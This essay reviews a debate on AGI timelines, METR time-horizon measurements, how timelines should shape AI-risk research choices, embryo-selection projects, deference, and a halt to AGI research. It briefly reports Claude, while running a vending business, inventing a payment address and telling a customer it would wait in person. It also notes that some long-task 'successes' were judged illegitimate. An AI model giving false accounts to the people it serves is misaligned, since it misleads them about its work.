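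This is good evidence for Demski's mechanism, and it arrived earlier than his scenario required. It bears much less on Benson-Tilsen's objection, because he had explicitly set aside the question of how fast companies can do what they already do. He would probably regard a better pretraining recipe as more of the same work. In a related warning about tests of AI research ability, METR (2026) said in July that an agent might solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

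### Why the odds fall after 2030

Benson-Tilsen noticed that Demski's hazard rate, the chance of superintelligence in a given year if it hasn't arrived before, seemed to drop sharply after about five years. Demski's first reason was that companies can't keep multiplying their computing power. By 2028 to 2030, the next increase would cost trillions of dollars, need too much electricity and take too long to build. If investors lost interest sooner, the companies would have to fund themselves from product revenue. His second reason was that failing to reach superintelligence by then would be evidence that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the wrong approach.

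The drop baffled Benson-Tilsen. He asked why the missing piece should be either one or two more increases in scale or something decades away, when it could as easily be a little, a fair amount, or a lot more work on the algorithms. He accepted that the yearly odds might be high now and decline later, but he wanted them spread over more years. His reasons were that new resources take time to reach the right projects, and that an insight takes time to implement and leads to smaller insights. He thought a forecast with two separate peaks made sense only for someone with a very specific method in mind, one whose failure would be evidence against all similar methods. A commenter proposed such a method, using models that generate changing three-dimensional scenes as a kind of imagination, but Benson-Tilsen found it implausible.

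An illustrative calculation makes the disagreement easier to see. The numbers are invented and belong to neither man. Suppose there is a 35% chance that current methods suffice for superintelligence. If they do, it arrives by 2030 with probability 80%, and if they don't, with probability 3%. The overall chance is

0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.03 ≈ 30%.

If 2030 passes without success, the chance that current methods suffice falls to

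(0.35 × 0.20) / (0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.97) ≈ 10%.

To spread the forecast over more years, suppose instead that methods that do suffice have only a 40% chance of success by 2030, because nobody knows how much more work they need. The last two columns give the odds for the next five years if there is no success by 2030. The first assumes that the hazard rate within each case stays the same, and the second that it falls to a third because computing power grows more slowly.

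| Success by 2030 if current methods suffice | Overall odds by 2030 | Chance that current methods suffice, after failure | Next five years, same pace | Next five years, a third of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 40% | 16% | 25% | 12% | 5% |

The smeared forecast removes most of the drop that comes from learning, but it also removes the high odds. Demski can reach 30% from this starting point only if he is confident that the methods will work by 2030 if they work at all. The smeared forecast gives 16%, close to the 15% that Benson-Tilsen said would not have struck him as so unusual.

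The drop caused by slower growth in computing power remains after the smearing, so his objection applies to only one of Demski's two reasons. The size of that drop is very uncertain, though. The computers built by 2030 will still be there in 2031, and one commenter expected AGI in the 2030s even if language models stall, because researchers will be able to run many cheap experiments at roughly human-brain scale.

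Progress could also slow before the money runs out. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If companies did slow down, it would be during the years to which Demski assigns most of his probability.

### The argument from agency

Wyeth thought Benson-Tilsen had overlooked the best argument on his own side. In mid-2025 models were plainly bad at agency, or getting things done, whereas people can argue endlessly about whether a model is creative. Claude had run a small vending business at Anthropic, and Wyeth thought a high-school student would have done better. Toner recalls in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Claude made up the address for its payments, sold metal objects at a loss, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop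 in a navy blazer and a red tie. As far as Wyeth knew, no model had finished Pokémon without people adjusting its supporting software during the game.

He also drew on METR's research, apparently *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It had moved him slightly towards shorter timelines, because it found exponential progress in many kinds of task. But tasks that needed more agency were generally years behind, and progress in self-driving was much slower. He suspected that serious research also needs agency, and that models would therefore hit this limit before they could automate it.

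Benson-Tilsen did not adopt the argument. He wouldn't have been very surprised to see self-driving cars or AI shop managers working soon, and he didn't think either would show that AGI was close. Others in the thread pointed out that developers had barely begun to train models for such tasks. One commenter said the first working method for training tool-using agents appeared in late 2024, and expected the models of 2026 to give the first reasonable idea of what that method could do.

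Wyeth called agency his crux. If models became competent agents, he would put the probability of short timelines at 75% or more. When asked for something measurable, he said he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours.

A time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

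Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, within Wyeth's range about seven months after the dialogue. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives this figure, corrected from a first estimate of 14.5 hours, and a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

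Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in an AI publication, the *AI 2027* team called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and took that to suggest a median of three years to AGI. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Extrapolating from longer software tasks to AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense still requires the premise he kept asking for. Demski's argument requires less extrapolation, because his scenario starts with AI that can program well enough to speed up research.

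The measurements are rough, however. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human task times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and it couldn't rule out 60%. Those cuts would reduce a 12-hour horizon to 8.4 or 4.8 hours. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In January METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images, which may be much of the trouble with Pokémon.

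Wyeth also asked for realistic tasks, but METR's are more self-contained and clearly specified than most jobs, and a program scores the result. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon well short of eight hours. The two measures don't match exactly, because METR times people who are new to a task, and they take longer than a researcher who knows the code. Agents have passed Wyeth's threshold on METR's tasks but probably not on OpenAI's. If the success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks keeps rising at a constant rate, it will pass 50% in early 2027.

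## How should beliefs about timelines shape the choice of research?

Benson-Tilsen thinks people who work on AI risk would neglect slow projects even if they all correctly believed AGI was near. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he describes how each funder or researcher ranks projects by that shared belief and carries out the top few, which all pay off within ten years. A project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 ranks lower on every list, so it gets nothing. A single planner with all the money would set some aside for it.

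He thinks the neglect then sustains itself. People don't propose slow projects because they expect no funding. Funders see no good slow proposals and don't much mind because they think AGI is coming soon.

Another reason is that he expects everyone to die if AGI arrives within five years, because nobody will have learned to make it safe by then. Many people can do nothing about that case, so he would rather they work on something that helps in 20 or 50 years than worry about it.

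### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives early, and that people can prepare for early or late arrival but no project helps with both. Let x be the share of effort that goes to the early case. If the benefit in each case grows with the logarithm of effort, so that every doubling adds the same amount, the expected benefit is

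0.6 · ln(x) + 0.4 · ln(1 − x).

This is largest at x = 0.6, so the best split is 60 to 40. But if each person separately works on the more likely case, the split is 100 to 0.

Suppose the benefit counts twice as much in early worlds. The first term becomes 1.2 · ln(x), and the best share for the early case rises to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4), or 75%. But if instead people get twice as much done per hour when they prepare for early arrival, the term becomes 0.6 · ln(2x). This only adds a constant, so the best split stays at 60 to 40.

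The table gives the best share for the early case at odds like those in the dialogue. The last column is for people who are as pessimistic as Benson-Tilsen about what anyone can achieve in early worlds.

| Chance of early arrival | Benefit counts equally | Counts double in early worlds | Counts a fifth as much in early worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 23% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 8% |
| 4% | 4% | 8% | 1% |

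Someone who gives early arrival a 60% chance but has little hope for those worlds should prepare for them less than someone who gives it 30% and thinks the benefit there counts double. So two people can agree about dates and still disagree about what to work on.

For a person choosing what to work on next, the way effort is already divided also matters. If 90% of it goes to the early case, and that case has a 60% chance of being right, then with equal benefits the next hour does six times as much good when spent on the late case. Benson-Tilsen believes the real split is lopsided but gives no figures.

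The example depends heavily on the logarithm, which makes zero effort infinitely bad, so every case gets some effort. Putting everything into the better option would be right if returns didn't diminish, and could be right if a slow project needs a large minimum of effort before it achieves anything. The example also assumes that nobody can wait, but a funder can invest the money and spend it later if AGI doesn't arrive early.

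### Do early worlds deserve extra weight?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, reaches a conclusion close to Benson-Tilsen's, though his odds differ. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow view of timelines, so people should plan for the whole range. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, which more than makes up for that loss. He thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily.

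In a comment under Ord's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed about the uncertainty but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He argued mainly that a given effort would make more difference if AGI came early, because few people now work on early scenarios, plans can be made for a world much like today's, the danger is greater, and people think better about concrete, nearby things. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AGI comes late, and thought work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if it comes early.

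In the example above, the logarithm already accounts for neglect, and better-fitted plans only raise the work done per hour. The remaining reason to give early worlds extra weight is that they are more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen also thinks early worlds are the most dangerous, but he concludes that many people should work on something else. Greater danger justifies extra weight only if effort can still reduce it, so the choice between the two views depends on whether anyone could make AGI safe within a few years.

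Greenblatt's point about transfer is harder to answer. If work for the early case keeps most of its value later, a lopsided split does less damage than the example suggests. But that work still doesn't help slow projects that are completely different. Someone replying to Greenblatt also doubted that work for short timelines does little harm if timelines are long, because AI companies use the belief in short timelines to justify advancing the technology.

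Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that leverage depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once may do the most good in the shortest scenario. Funders do better with more time, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Forethought also considers the growth of the community. It estimates that effective altruism, a movement that funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year in the past. At those rates, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

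The note favours timelines of ten years or more for work on making the future go well once people have avoided an AI takeover. Greenblatt was sympathetic to a similar point and called it the best counterargument to his view, but he was not convinced that such work should take a large share of the effort.

### Research that an AI could finish

These arguments all assume that a slow project is worthless if AGI arrives first. Vladimir Nesov, whose analysis of computing power Demski had used, disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He expects AI systems to take over much of alignment research, the attempt to make AI do what people intend, before the most dangerous systems exist. People will then have to tell these systems what to work on, and a half-finished research programme gives the systems something specific to continue. The better people understand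 the programme, the better they can direct the AI. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about which questions matter.

Nesov's argument doesn't depend on long timelines being possible. It applies most to theory that humans alone might need decades to make useful, and he names agent foundations, a field Benson-Tilsen and Demski had both worked in.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody has to choose to run the research. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research programme, their AIs probably won't pursue it, so its supporters should spend more time making it credible. Another commenter, johnswentworth, thought outsiders could direct the AI themselves, because companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best. Others doubted that companies would keep selling such access, or that they would leave outsiders enough computing power.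 By August 2026 there was some reason to share the doubt, since the Claude that improved the bound on the Riemann zeros was a research version.

One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half-finished work has some value, but guessed that short timelines still cut that value by a factor of ten. He argued that theory takes time away from work on existing AI systems and policy, and that a mistaken research programme could mislead the AI that was meant to finish the work. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before. Another critic said that an AI capable of finishing the work would be untrustworthy.

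The mathematics of 2026 supports part of Nesov's case. AI systems have made rapid progress on questions that people had already stated precisely, such as Hopf's question about the six-dimensional sphere. A research programme that has reached such questions is a good candidate for handing over to AI systems. One that still lacks the right concepts is a worse candidate, particularly if Benson-Tilsen is right about what language models can't do. He might well say that most of the theory of intelligence still lacks those concepts.

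### Smarter people

Benson-Tilsen's own slow project is to make people more intelligent. He works on it through the Berkeley Genomics Project, a two-person organisation that promotes reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents make choices about their future children's genes. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), he argues that humanity is short of good ideas and that ideas depend on brainpower. If parents had safe and powerful methods, he argues, many would choose to have smarter children, who would be better at very hard problems, including the danger from AI. The same methods would reduce the risk of many diseases.

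The project focuses on methods that are further off, such as choosing among whole chromosomes, rather than competing with the large fields of gene editing and reproductive medicine. Benson-Tilsen thinks academics neglect these methods to avoid controversy and because funding rules restrict research on embryos. By December 2025 the project had held a summit with more than 100 people and published a book on possible methods. It planned to draft safety standards and set up an independent body to check genetic predictions. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that regulation blocks much of the field and that neither member of the team trained as a biologist or geneticist.

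One objection is that AGI may come first. Benson-Tilsen writes only that there is a "quite substantial chance" of having enough time. Children need about 20 years to grow up, so if the methods took another ten years to develop, the first researchers born using these methods would start work around 2055. Under his 2023 forecast, the chance that AGI won't have arrived by then is roughly three in four.

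For people with shorter timelines, the choice of research also depends on the odds of AGI after 2030. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and 1% a year after that should expect a 54% chance of reaching 2055 without it. With 16% by 2030 and 4% a year after that, the chance is only 30%. Demski expects the yearly odds to drop sharply after 2030, so his forecast may give slow projects more time than one with lower odds by 2030 but no such drop.

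In his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen argued that if enhanced people are the only ones who could solve alignment in time, producing them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Either would give them an extra year before AGI arrives. That forecast gives AGI about a one-percentage-point chance of arriving in each year around the middle of the century, so producing enhanced people a year sooner adds about one point to the chance that they arrive first. One point is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. But the argument depends on enhanced people using their intelligence to make AI safe, and some would probably use it to build AGI faster.

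### Borrowed timelines

Benson-Tilsen suspects that many people who plan around short timelines got them from somebody else. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he argues that most resources for reducing existential risk are directed by a presumption that AGI is less than ten years away, and that this consensus is overconfident and less of a consensus than it looks. If ten people give the same forecast but eight of them took it from the other two, a listener will probably count ten independent opinions instead of two, and may then add to the apparent consensus by repeating the forecast.

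He asks people to say when they are deferring, and to whom, so that critics can argue with the person who has their own reasons for the view. He doesn't ask them to stop deferring, since nobody can become an expert on every question that matters to them. For example, when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he explained how it would help with AI. He now wishes he had first said that he did it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, was working on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks too many people followed Yudkowsky into technical research, and too few tried to persuade the world not to build AGI.

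Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on the subject, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky's mistakes had been visible at the time. He thought people planning a career in AI risk could have studied the main strategic questions for themselves. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had for years been telling newcomers to defer less, but that each of those questions could take a whole career to study. His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, adds that deference cuts people off from a strong source of motivation.

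Greenblatt already tries to keep other people from counting the same opinion twice by usually stating odds close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. Demski also did roughly what Benson-Tilsen asks for when he admitted that his timelines depended on his latest conversation.

The problem affects Ord's argument too. Ord thinks people should widen their forecasts because informed experts disagree, and suggests that averaging three well-known forecasts is a reasonable approach. That works well if the experts reached their views independently, but if many of them copied one another, the true uncertainty is wider than the spread of their forecasts.

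### Stopping

Benson-Tilsen's and Demski's odds both lead to the policy the dialogue closes with, a halt to all AGI research. Cole Wyeth also wanted a pause.

A simple comparison shows why the odds matter so little here. Let p be the chance that continued research produces AGI in some period, H the expected harm if it does, and B the expected benefit. Let C be what a halt costs whether or not AGI was coming, such as enforcement and the loss of useful research. A halt is worthwhile if

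p · (H − B) > C.

If AGI is unlikely to come soon, a halt prevents less harm, but it also gives up less benefit, because the benefit was also unlikely to come soon. So p can't change which of H and B is larger. It matters only when they are weighed against C, and H is enormous if AGI would probably kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of killing them all amounts to eight million expected deaths, and Demski's and Benson-Tilsen's odds are both well above 0.1%. Someone who thinks AGI would probably be safe, or that no halt could be enforced, has reason to reject the call for a halt, but neither reason depends on timelines.

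Timelines do affect how people should try to bring about a halt. If AGI may be a few years away, they need rules that governments can adopt quickly. If they have decades, they could also try what Benson-Tilsen calls "confrontation-worthy empathy", which means understanding AI researchers well enough that they listen when told their success would kill everyone. A commenter under Ord's post argued that short timelines strengthen the case for delay, because they leave less chance of solving alignment in time. Delay would also help the slow projects, because even if more money brought the first enhanced children sooner, they would still need 20 years to grow up.
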